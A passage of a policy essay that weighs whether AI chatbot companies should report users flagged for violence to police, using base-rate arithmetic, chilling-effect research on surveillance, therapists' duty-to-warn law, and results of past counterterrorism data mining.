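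OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded part of the argument. In April he wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The families also allege in their lawsuit that the attack was a foreseeable result of the way OpenAI designed ChatGPT, so they object to the product as well as to the failure to alert police. A person can accept one complaint without the other. Michael German, a former FBI agent, warned Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind produces many false alarms, yet he too thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm.

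### How reviews in sequence raise precision

None of these people has to deny that most flags are wrong. Their technical reply to the base-rate objection is that a flag is only the first of several tests, and that tests in sequence multiply. With n tests, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes:

odds after all tests = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the likelihood ratio of one test, measured on the cases that reach it.

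In the billion-user example, the software flags 900 of the 1,000 planners and about a million harmless users. Suppose a first reviewer sends 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones to a specialist, who passes on 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones they receive.

| Stage | Planners left | Harmless users left | Precision | Likelihood ratio of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% | |
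| Software flag | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 900 |
| First review | 720 | 10,000 | 6.7% | 80 |
| Specialist review | 576 | 200 | 74% | 40 |

The three ratios multiply to 2.88 million, which turns starting odds of about one to a million into 2.88 to 1. About three-quarters of the referrals therefore concern real planners. More than 99.9% of the software's flags were wrong, but the two reviews have a combined ratio of 3,200, well above the roughly 1,100 needed for half of the referrals to be correct.

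Each added review raises precision but also misses more planners. The software misses 100, the first reviewer drops 180 and the specialist drops 144, so 42% of planners are never referred. A fourth test as good as the specialist would raise precision to 99% and the share missed to 54%.

Some people who plan violence never have their chats screened. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had more than 9 million users on corporate plans, whose terms largely prevent OpenAI from seeing what users write. One specialist said he knew of half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces.

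The first review would still take about 100 full-time staff, or about 167,000 hours a year. If the specialists spent two hours on each of their 10,720 cases, that would add about 21,000 hours, or 13 more people. In total, staff would spend about 240 hours reading for every referral, nearly nine-tenths of it on the first review. If better software wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, about ten people could do the first review.

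The example produces 776 referrals a year, close to the 800 or so implied by OpenAI's published quarterly figure. The match is a coincidence and can't be used to estimate OpenAI's precision, because the pass rates are assumptions rather than measurements of real reviewers.

### The data-mining researchers' version

Data-mining researchers gave the same reply to critics of counterterrorism programs. Ted Senator, in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), wrote that the false-positive criticism assumes a single test, which no competent designer would rely on. In his example of 300 million people, 3,000 of them dangerous, one test with 99.9% accuracy would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. He then proposed using two independent tests, with 99% and 99.9% accuracy, on only a high-risk 5% of the population whose members were ten times more likely to be dangerous.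 He wrote that these tests, followed by a search of the links between people, would detect "almost all groups of reasonable size."

The result depends on the dangerous people working in groups. If "ten times more likely" means compared with everyone else, the high-risk 5% contains only about a third of the 3,000 dangerous people. The two tests would find nearly all of that third with about 150 false alarms, a precision of 87%, but the other two-thirds would never be tested. If the members of a five-person cell fell into the high-risk group independently, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one would be detected, and investigators could trace the others from there. A person acting alone would have a 34% chance of being detected. Senator called the problem of lone attackers the most serious criticism he considered.

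In a slide hosted by the digital rights group EFF, other researchers acknowledged the base-rate problem but suggested that links between people would also expose false alarms. An innocent person flagged as a terrorist would remain unconnected to any other suspicious activity, whereas a real terrorist would probably have connections. Like the simulation by Jensen and colleagues, this approach suits conspiracies. It could do harm if applied to chatbot users, because someone who attacks alone, as Van Rootselaar did, would look like a false alarm.

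Senator's advice on tuning also suits chatbots poorly, because with a billion users even the first test has to be strict. He wanted the first test in a large screening system to miss as few real cases as possible and leave the false positives to later stages. Suppose the chat software caught 99% of planners but also flagged 1% of harmless users. With the same two reviews, the company would refer 634 planners instead of 576, but it would also refer 2,000 harmless users, which would lower precision to 24%. The first review would need nearly 1,000 people.

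### When reviewers share a blind spot

A company can multiply likelihood ratios safely only if it measures each reviewer's error rate on the cases that reviewer will see. Senator specified independent stages and also recommended layers of defense with "uncorrelated errors," but both are hard to achieve when every stage reads the same text. If the specialist flags 20% of the 10,000 remaining harmless users instead of 2%, the company refers 2,000 of them along with the 576 planners, and precision falls from 74% to 22%.

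A small number of hard cases could undo most of the specialist's work. If 1,840 of the 10,000 had written fiction or empty threats that no reader could distinguish from a real plan, and the specialist cleared 98% of the rest, the company would again refer about 2,000 harmless users. Those 1,840 people are fewer than two in every million users.

One advantage of shared judgment is that the specialist also drops fewer planners. If the specialist accepted every planner the first reviewer had accepted, the company would refer 720 planners and miss only 28% of planners overall. Precision would still be just 26%, because the company would also refer the 2,000 harmless users.

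A later stage therefore helps most when it brings new information, which is the best argument for involving the police before a company is sure. Suppose a record of gun ownership or violence is ten times as common among the real planners who reach this point as among the harmless users. If the police found such a record, a case with a 22% chance of being real would rise to 74%. However, the company would first have to send the police all the cases with a 22% chance, and most of those concern harmless people.

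In Tumbler Ridge the police did have a record of visiting Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removing guns. According to Mother Jones, doctors had also hospitalized her against her will, and in 2023 she had started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. A supporter of reporting can argue that OpenAI's information would have meant far more to officers who knew all this than it did to OpenAI. A skeptic can answer that the police already had plenty of warnings and another might have changed little. The guns they had taken and returned were not the ones she used. Neither side can settle this, because OpenAI never made the report.

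### What a written plan adds

Supporters also respond to the problem of look-alike cases by arguing that a chatbot user, unlike a traveler or a shopper, may state the plan outright. Senator acknowledged that people mostly raise money, buy materials and communicate for legitimate reasons, so records of these activities are weak evidence of intent.

A single detailed statement could in principle provide as much evidence as several reviews. Suppose one planner in five tells the chatbot whom they will attack, when, and with what weapon, while only one harmless user in five million writes anything similar in a year. The likelihood ratio is then a million. A company that referred every such user would report 200 planners and 200 harmless people, a precision of 50% before further investigation, and would miss the other 800 planners.

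OpenAI's older criteria seem to have worked roughly like this, since O'Leary describes the change as allowing for users who do not discuss target, means and timing. Requiring all three details excludes most people who are only venting, but also planners who say less. If looser criteria caught half of the planners but also flagged one harmless user in 200,000, the company would refer 500 planners and 5,000 harmless people, for an overall precision of 9%. Of the 5,100 added referrals, 300, or about 6%, would be correct. The precision of the added referrals is therefore a better test of a lower threshold than overall precision, which makes the change look more accurate than it is.

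The argument also applies only to people who say what they mean. A scenario labeled as fiction could come from a novelist or from someone who has learned that the label works, and Van Rootselaar's second account was reportedly an example of the latter. If planners learn to disguise their questions while harmless users keep writing openly, the likelihood ratio of an explicit threat will fall over time. Senator answered the equivalent worry about terrorists by arguing that not every attacker can invent a new method, so blocking the known ones still stops some attackers. That is less reassuring here, because anyone can add the word "hypothetically" to a question.

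### The accounts that nobody heard about

OpenAI declined to report at least one user who went on to kill, Van Rootselaar. Nobody outside the company knows how many accounts looked as alarming as hers in 2025. If there were 50 and the other 49 users hurt no one, about 2% of such users became killers, and many people would want the police to hear about all 50. If there were 5,000, the figure is 0.02%, and reporting every user who met the threshold that would have caught her would have sent police after 4,999 people who hurt no one. The public record is consistent with both numbers. A dozen employees debated her case, which suggests it was unusual but doesn't show how unusual.

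News coverage can't show how often the company is right not to report a user, because it selects cases by their outcome. When a flagged user whom the company did not report kills someone, police search the chat history and reporters find the old flag, but no story appears when such a user does nothing. Every well-known unreported case will therefore seem to support a lower reporting threshold, even if nearly all of the company's decisions not to report were right.

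O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account has a similar weakness. She made it when everyone knew the outcome, about the one case the new criteria had to include. Hank Asher's list of suspects after September 11 had the same flaw. A fair test would give reviewers a mixed set of old flagged accounts, without the outcomes, and count how many harmless users they would refer in order to catch this account's user.

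OpenAI could supply part of the answer by publishing how many accounts its staff escalated for violence in 2025 and then decided not to refer. The uncertainty would still be wide. If the company had closed 1,000 such cases and exactly one user had attacked, the true attack rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40,000 to one in 180. Canada may be able to get the number without waiting for OpenAI to publish it. Solomon has said that the country's AI safety institute now has access to all of OpenAI's "protocols," according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Allegedly Did Not Alert RCMP After ChatGPT Flagged Violent Chats*. However, the institute would need the case files to get the number, because protocols only describe how reviewers are supposed to decide.

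## The civil-liberties objection and the evidence on chilling effects

Civil-liberties critics oppose routine reporting even when most referrals are right, because a company can find one dangerous user only by screening everyone else's private conversations. They also argue that a wrong referral can do lasting damage, and that people who know about the screening will stop reading, writing or asking for help. Researchers have tested this last claim several times, though mostly on search engines and Wikipedia.

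### Private speech and routine reports

After the Tumbler Ridge killings, Canadian ministers considered extending the Online Harms Act, a lapsed bill on social media, to chatbots. The law professor Michael Geist, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate*, objected that the bill deliberately excluded private speech. It exempted private messaging and, apart from a narrow exception for child abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these protections after critics warned that its 2021 proposal, which suggested monitoring and rapid reports to the police, would encourage companies to over-report. A chatbot prompt has no audience, so Geist sees little difference between it and a search query, a text message or an email, and thinks the same safeguards should apply.

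The comparison with email fits what users expect better than it fits what the company does. An email provider only carries messages, while a chatbot reads them and writes the replies. A company whose product might help someone plan a shooting has a reason to look that an email provider lacks. But that is mainly a reason to refuse the help, and reporting the user to the police needs a further argument.

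Two weeks after the attack, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) advised ministers against relying mainly on reports to the police. Owen and Hayes, both researchers at McGill University, wrote that mandatory reporting would make companies disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections" (Canada's constitutional rights). They also regard reporting as a last resort that does nothing until harm is imminent, and would focus more on how companies design chatbots and assess their risks. According to their memo, OpenAI's own reason for not reporting was that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced at their homes. Owen and Hayes find this concern reasonable but want a regulator to set the terms.

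Emily Laidlaw, who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, is more open to a reporting duty. She told The Canadian Press (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026) that the police should hear about real concerns even when a threat isn't imminent. But she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable," because the police could not handle the volume and companies would report harmless behavior. She also expected a legal standard to differ little from the policy OpenAI said it already had.

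Others doubt that any such power would stay narrow. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, says that governments able to demand personal information always find another reason to want it. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of parliament, has proposed that a judge should decide when to release such information. The American Civil Liberties Union made a related argument in 2015, when it sued the US National Security Agency over what it called suspicionless searches of internet traffic. The police normally need grounds to suspect someone before they read that person's messages, but screening covers everyone's messages in order to find suspects. A company isn't the state, and its users have accepted its terms, but that matters less if it routinely passes what it finds to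 the police.

Osman reports that Owen answers the privacy argument by saying that companies already monitor conversations and that the public doesn't know how, by whom or on what terms. So rejecting a reporting law would not make chats private. Geist also wants a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, so the two agree on transparency but disagree about the Online Harms Act.

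### What a false report can do to a person

The best-known false report of this kind began in February 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment (Kashmir Hill, The New York Times, 2022). His phone copied the photos to his Google account, where software that looks for previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Google closed the account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number.

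The San Francisco police obtained warrants for a Google user's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach him, because his phone number and email no longer worked. Google still refused to restore his account. Its software had correctly recognized a picture of a child's genitals, but the picture didn't show that a nurse had asked for it. A chat reviewer faces the same problem when a threat is a line from a screenplay and the log doesn't show that.

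Most of the lasting damage came from Google's ban, which stayed in place after the police finding. Losing a chatbot account usually does less harm than losing an email address and a phone number. But a referral can do more harm than a ban if it brings armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman, during a wellness check. The officer said she had approached him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, about a fifth of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness.

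Those deaths show that the danger is real, but they don't establish the risk per visit because the database leaves out visits that end peacefully, as most probably do. Even a peaceful visit can frighten a teenager or reveal to parents what the teenager had told only a chatbot. A wrong report can also lead to custody, as may have happened to the Brazilian farmer.

False referrals would also be concentrated in a small group. The earlier example of two-stage review produced 200 false referrals a year among a billion users, or one in five million. If all 200 came from a million harmless users who write about violence while in distress, each would face an annual risk of one in 5,000. The average for all users is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone with violent intrusive thoughts, who may also have the most to gain from talking about them.

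### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people avoided sensitive subjects afterward. He counted monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." He also asked 415 people recruited online how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring. The average response was 2.62 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

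Penney fitted two straight lines to the data, one before the disclosures and one after:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A + β₃M + error

Here A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and M is the number of months since the disclosures. β₁ is the earlier monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in that trend afterwards. If surveillance deterred readers immediately, β₂ should be negative, and if the effect kept growing, β₃ should be negative too.

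| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| 47, without the article on Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies, without outliers | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Penney excluded the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, then began falling by about 26,000 a month, which Penney took as a sign of a lasting chilling effect.

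The last row matters most for estimating the size of the effect. Views of all English Wikipedia fell by 15%, so Penney attributed only the remaining 10 or 11 points of the fall in views of the sensitive articles to a possible chill. The comparison with articles about security agencies is less stable. Their views fell by 19%, only 7 points less than views of the sensitive articles. After a correction for the correlation between each month's views and the previous month's, the falls were 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security agency articles, a gap of 18 points. Only one of these falls is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ, so a direct test of the gap would be more informative.

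*Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, praised the study's care in choosing and checking its data. Salzberg (2019), the US government's expert in the NSA lawsuit, was much more critical. His *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* pointed out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing took place on April 15, so the decline could partly reflect fading interest in bombs. A model that allows only one turning point, in June, can show a significant change there even if the real one came earlier.

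In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that Salzberg had highlighted articles that worried few people, such as those on Pakistan and Iran. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose before June and fell afterwards. But people might have read these articles because of the Boston bombing that April, and the one on ammonium nitrate also because a stock of it exploded at a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, two days later. Penney replaced that article's 138,363 views for April with 49,316, the average of March and May, and still found a fall in June. Salzberg objected that the April figure was a real observation, not an error.

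The evidence for a lasting chill is weaker than for a sudden one. Penney's counts for individual articles left out mobile views, which Salzberg estimated had grown from 12% to 32% of Wikipedia's traffic during the study. If total readership had stayed constant, that shift would have cut desktop views by 23%. Because the shift was gradual, it explains a falling trend better than a sudden drop. Salzberg also found that views in 2015 and 2016, after a rough adjustment for mobile use, were at or above their earlier levels. A temporary fall of around a tenth is plausible, but the bombing was so close to the disclosures that the fall could also be much smaller.

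### Google searches and a fictional Facebook post

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) used a broader sample, with weekly Google search data for 2013 on 282 terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. The terms came from the same government monitoring list, from a list of personally embarrassing subjects, and from Google's most popular searches, which served as a comparison. Nearly 6,000 people recruited online each rated one term on measures including how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

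Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 10% after the disclosures. Tucker's earlier summary for Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gave a fall of about 5% for the United States. Google publishes a relative index rather than the number of searches, so a term's index can fall when people search for it as often as before but search more for other things. Neither figure can be converted into a number of people who avoided these searches.

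Thomas Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, noted that searches in other privacy-sensitive categories fell too. He wrote that either something besides fear of the government was at work or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. The second is possible, and it would matter for chatbots because people tell them things that are embarrassing but legal. In the 2015 version of the study, the fall in personally sensitive searches came mainly from countries outside the United States. Salzberg added that a 2017 version, which adjusted for more variables, appeared to find a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

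People also did little to protect themselves. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked American web users for about seven months and found that the share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. Use of Tor, a system that hides what people do online, rose by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks. These findings make it less likely that there was a large, lasting change in behavior, but they don't contradict the other studies, since avoiding a subject takes less effort than installing software.

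Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, avoided the problem of other news with an experiment. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq, though Social Science Space (2016) gives the number as 224. She reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. She then asked the participants how likely they were to comment on the post, like it, share it or write a similar one (Quartz, *research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse*).

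The reminder made people who supported surveillance, and to a lesser extent those who merely tolerated it, less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority and more willing when they thought they were in the majority. Stoycheff acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), that the reason was unclear, because the usual measure of fear of isolation doesn't capture fear of the government. The experiment measured what people said they would do about an invented post. It is a weak guide to chatbots, because a private chat has no audience in which the user could be in the majority or minority.

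Surveys conflict on how much surveillance changes people's behavior. Marthews and Tucker cite a late-2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN, in which 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the Snowden disclosures. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond. In *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, Keller describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1% had not changed what they did online. If the remaining tenth or so did change something, the effect is still substantial in a group with unusual reason to worry.

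### What chatbot users believe and leave unsaid

These results could understate or overstate the effect on chatbot users. People tell a chatbot far more than they type into a search box, and the chatbot company may call the police, so users have more reason to hold back. But they may also depend on the chatbot more than on any single encyclopedia article. Osman writes that users tend to see these conversations as private, like a diary or a talk with a friend.

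Many users seem to misunderstand who can read their chats. In a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that their chats had the same legal protections as a therapist's records. Someone who works with users' prompts told Cox that users don't know people read them. These interviews and one insider's opinion can't show how common the mistake is, but users who make it have no reason to fear that their chats will be reported.

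Osman cites an August 2025 poll in which 83% of Canadians were concerned about their privacy when it came to AI. In an earlier survey for Canada's privacy commissioner, only 40% believed that businesses respected their privacy rights, while 62% believed the government did. Neither result shows that anyone changed what they typed, and the Snowden research suggests that general worry about privacy predicts behavior poorly.

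Usage figures don't settle whether there is a chilling effect either. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it refers some threats to the police, yet ChatGPT grew from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to more than 900 million by early 2026. There was no large boycott, but people who stop mentioning violent thoughts to ChatGPT can keep using it for recipes and homework, and they would still be counted as users. There is no good estimate of how many people have stopped.

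### Therapists who must warn

The closest precedent for reporting private conversations is a legal duty on therapists. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go. He never returned to therapy, and about two months later he killed Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her or her parents, who sued the university.

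California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976 it broadened this to a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a therapist could meet the duty by warning the victim, hospitalizing the patient or notifying the authorities, depending on the case. By 2012, 23 states had statutes imposing a mandatory duty to warn or protect. Both sides of the chatbot debate can cite the original case, because a warning might have saved the victim, Tarasoff, but the report to the police failed to stop the patient, Poddar, and may have ended his treatment.

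Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested whether duty-to-warn laws might cause deaths by discouraging people from seeking treatment. States adopted different kinds of law at different times, so Edwards could compare the change in homicide rates in states that adopted one with the change elsewhere in the same years. This method, a fixed-effects model, removes permanent differences between states and changes that affect the whole country equally. *Doing Their Duty* concludes that mandatory laws caused a 5% increase in homicides.

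A 5% rise in homicides is a large effect for a rule about therapists. If current and potential therapy patients committed a tenth of all homicides before the laws, they would have had to commit 50% more to raise the total by 5%. The fixed-effects model also can't account for a cause that changed more in some states than in others. Many states passed these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when violence linked to crack cocaine rose much faster in some states than in others. If the states with faster increases also tended to adopt mandatory laws, part of the 5% could be due to crack.

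Homicide rates alone can't show that patients avoided therapy. Therapists might also have turned away patients who seemed dangerous, or avoided asking about violence, to reduce their legal risk. Edwards's result would be more convincing if records showed that fewer potentially violent people entered treatment after the laws. When an AI company bans a user who describes violence, the effect can be similar to a therapist turning away a patient.

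The 5% figure should not be applied to chatbots, because therapists are trained to treat people and their patients usually know they are speaking to a professional with legal duties. Edwards's study is still a good reason to measure the harm a reporting rule might cause, because a rule that helps in some cases can increase violence overall.

### How silence affects detection

If people at risk stop writing openly, a screening system becomes less sensitive even though its software hasn't changed. Suppose a share c of planners and a share h of the harmless users who resemble them go quiet. Sensitivity falls from s to s(1 − c), and the false positive rate falls from f to f(1 − h), so the likelihood ratio becomes:

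(s/f) × (1 − c)/(1 − h)

In the earlier example, the company referred 576 planners and 200 harmless people. If 30% of planners and 10% of the harmless look-alikes go quiet, it refers 403 planners and 180 harmless people. Precision falls from 74% to 69%, and the share of planners the company misses rises from 42% to 60%.

If harmless people are more easily frightened than planners, precision goes up instead. If 10% of planners and 30% of look-alikes go silent, the company refers 518 planners and 140 harmless people, for a precision of 79%. A company that tracked only precision would think its screening had improved, even though it was missing more planners and many harmless people no longer felt able to speak.

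When planners stop talking, there may also be fewer chances to calm them down. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 planners would attack if the company made no referrals, and that referring a would-be attacker prevents the attack half the time. Referrals would then prevent about 29 attacks if no planners went quiet, and about 20 if 30% did. The planners who went quiet would include 270 who would not otherwise have attacked, some of them perhaps because a conversation helped. If more than about one in 13 of those 270 attacked because they had stopped talking, the reporting policy would cause more attacks than it prevented.

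One in 13 seems high, but many people who need help are not yet planning anything. Suppose a million angry or desperate users talk to the chatbot about how they feel, and 100,000 of them stop because they fear a police visit. If stopping led one in 5,000 of them to carry out an attack, those 20 attacks would cancel out the 20 that reporting prevented. Whether reporting saves lives could therefore depend on an effect too small to notice in ordinary usage data.

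This argument assumes that talking to a chatbot makes violence less likely. Talking to one may sometimes make violence more likely, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege in their lawsuit. If a chatbot encourages some users to commit violence, driving them away could prevent attacks. Better responses from chatbots would strengthen the civil-liberties argument, because users who stopped talking to them would lose something that helped them.

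### An experiment on chatbot users

A study of chat logs before and after Tumbler Ridge would have the same weakness as Penney's. People learned about OpenAI's monitoring from news about a massacre, which would itself have changed how often they discussed violence. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which users see a prominent notice about screening. One group would see only the existing privacy policy. A second would read that software screens chats, that staff may read flagged ones and that the company may contact the police. A third would read the same notice plus the number of referrals, which is tiny compared with the number of users. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether accurate figures reduce the fear.

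The main outcome would be the share of users who raise lawful but sensitive subjects, such as violent thoughts, abuse at home or suicidal feelings. Software could count these users without anyone reading their conversations. Researchers would later ask users whether they had disguised their questions, moved to another chatbot or talked to a person instead. The study should run for several months, because some of the reactions to Snowden's disclosures faded within weeks.

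If 1% of users raise such a subject in a month, an experiment with about 600,000 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.95%, a relative drop of 5%. That is a small sample for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But if one user in a million is a planner, each group would probably contain none. The closest available substitute is users whose chats the software had flagged for violence before the experiment began. Most of them would be harmless, but if they went quiet much more often than other users after reading the notice, the company would have good reason to expect the same of planners.

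## What counterterrorism data mining found

Most of the error rates in this dispute are assumptions, but since 2001 governments have searched real populations for attackers they had not yet identified. They used two methods. In a pattern search, analysts decide what a terrorist's records or behavior would look like and look for everyone who fits. In a suspect-led search, they start with a person or phone number they already have reason to suspect and look for associated contacts or movements. Jonas and Harper opposed pattern searches and supported suspect-led ones. The results mostly support their position, although collecting millions of extra records for suspect-led searches has added little.

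### Total Information Awareness

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched Total Information Awareness in 2002. Its managers reasoned that anyone preparing a major attack must buy and apply for things, leaving a trail that software could recognize. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), they wanted to connect visa and driver's license applications, car rentals, and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals with events such as arrests. The software would search everybody's records for suspicious combinations, and investigators would identify people only after it found one.

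Counterterrorism data mining modeled its searches on the September 11 plot. The hijackers had taken flying lessons, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, received money from abroad and called one another. None of these steps was illegal, and they looked like a plot only together and in hindsight. Hank Asher's list had the same weakness. A search built around that plot might find a similar one, but it would probably miss a lone gunman.

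DARPA expected to need three to five years to build a prototype of Total Information Awareness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. Congress cut off most of the funding in September 2003, after a public outcry. DARPA said it had developed the software using only intelligence data and invented records, so there is no list of flagged citizens to evaluate. The Defense Department's Inspector General, whose audit covered safeguards rather than accuracy, thought the technology could prove valuable against terrorism but criticized DARPA for paying too little attention to privacy.

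Much of the Total Information Awareness research continued under new names after Congress stopped the program. The National Research Council cites press reports that the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency (NSA), often under the same contracts. The legal scholar K. A. Taipale warned that ending the program was likely to be a pyrrhic victory for civil liberties, because similar projects continued where Congress could not easily review them. The program is poor evidence for either side because it ended before anyone could learn whether it worked, and any later results are secret.

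### Germany's search for sleepers

Some of the September 11 hijackers had lived in Germany, so the police there searched the population for "sleepers," terrorists who live unremarkable lives until they attack. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), state police forces collected records from universities, local residents' registers and the national register of foreigners. They selected Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students and who came from countries with a mostly Muslim population.

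In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, the police received about 5.2 million records and found 11,004 matches. The states together sent about 32,000 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other lists, such as holders of pilot's licenses. By the time of the ruling, more than four years later, the search had not uncovered any sleepers or led to any terrorism charges.

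Only about one record in 476 matched the profile. If every sleeper fit it, a match would have multiplied the odds that someone was a sleeper by about 476, roughly half the likelihood ratio of the hypothetical chatbot software. But sleepers were so rare that nearly all matches would still have been wrong. If the national list had included ten sleepers, only one match in 3,200 would have been correct. The police also had little else to search for because, as the court observed, sleepers take care to behave like everyone else.

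A Moroccan student at the University of Duisburg challenged the search, and the court ruled in his favor. It held that the police may run such a search only when specific facts indicate a specific danger, such as an attack in preparation, and that the general threat after September 11 did not meet this standard.

The court accepted that a method can be suitable even if it affects a great many people and produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases, so the low yield did not decide the case. It gave more weight to the number of people who had come under police suspicion without doing anything to prompt it, and to the risk of stigmatizing Muslims. Under this ruling, a more precise search could still have been illegal if the police could not point to a specific danger.

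### Watching passengers at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration looked for danger in people's behavior instead of their records. Beginning in fiscal year 2007, it stationed officers at airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and choose some for extra screening. The agency had spent about $900 million on the program by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed it in *Aviation Security* (2013). GAO had found in 2010 that the agency deployed the program without first validating the science behind it.

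For its 2013 review, GAO examined four analyses that pooled more than 400 studies from 60 years. People who used behavior to judge whether someone was lying did no better than chance, or only slightly better. GAO concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioral signs to identify dangerous passengers and advised limiting the program's funding.

A hypothetical officer who does slightly better than chance might pick out 54% of liars and 46% of honest people. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, so being picked out would barely change the odds that someone is lying. The pooled studies covered lie detection in general, so they don't measure the airport program's own error rates.

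The National Research Council had reviewed the same science in 2008. It found the strongest support for inferring simple emotions from behavior, weak support for inferring deception, and none for inferring terrorist intent. An officer may correctly recognize that a passenger is frightened without being able to tell whether the passenger is planning an attack or is afraid of flying.

### Telephone records that began with a suspect

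Outsiders have studied the NSA's telephone program more closely than any of the others. The agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001, and from 2006 it did so with a secret court's approval under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records included the numbers, date, time and duration of nearly all calls handled by certain phone companies, but not what anyone said.

Each search started from a single phone number, and one of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The NSA has always denied searching the raw records for patterns. Once a number was approved, analysts could retrieve the numbers in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those in turn. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, these three steps would return about a million numbers.

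After Edward Snowden revealed the phone records program, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined it with access to classified briefings and documents. The board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the board knew of no case involving a threat to the country in which the records had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

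The records gave investigators more leads on the contacts of people they already suspected and helped show that certain foreign plots had no American connection. However, the board found that the records largely duplicated what the FBI could collect itself.

New America, a Washington think tank, examined the cases of 225 people and found that the phone records had no discernible effect on preventing terrorist acts. The government used only one plot to justify the program, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver who gave $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In some of the other cases, the researchers could not tell whether surveillance warrants had started the investigation or come later.

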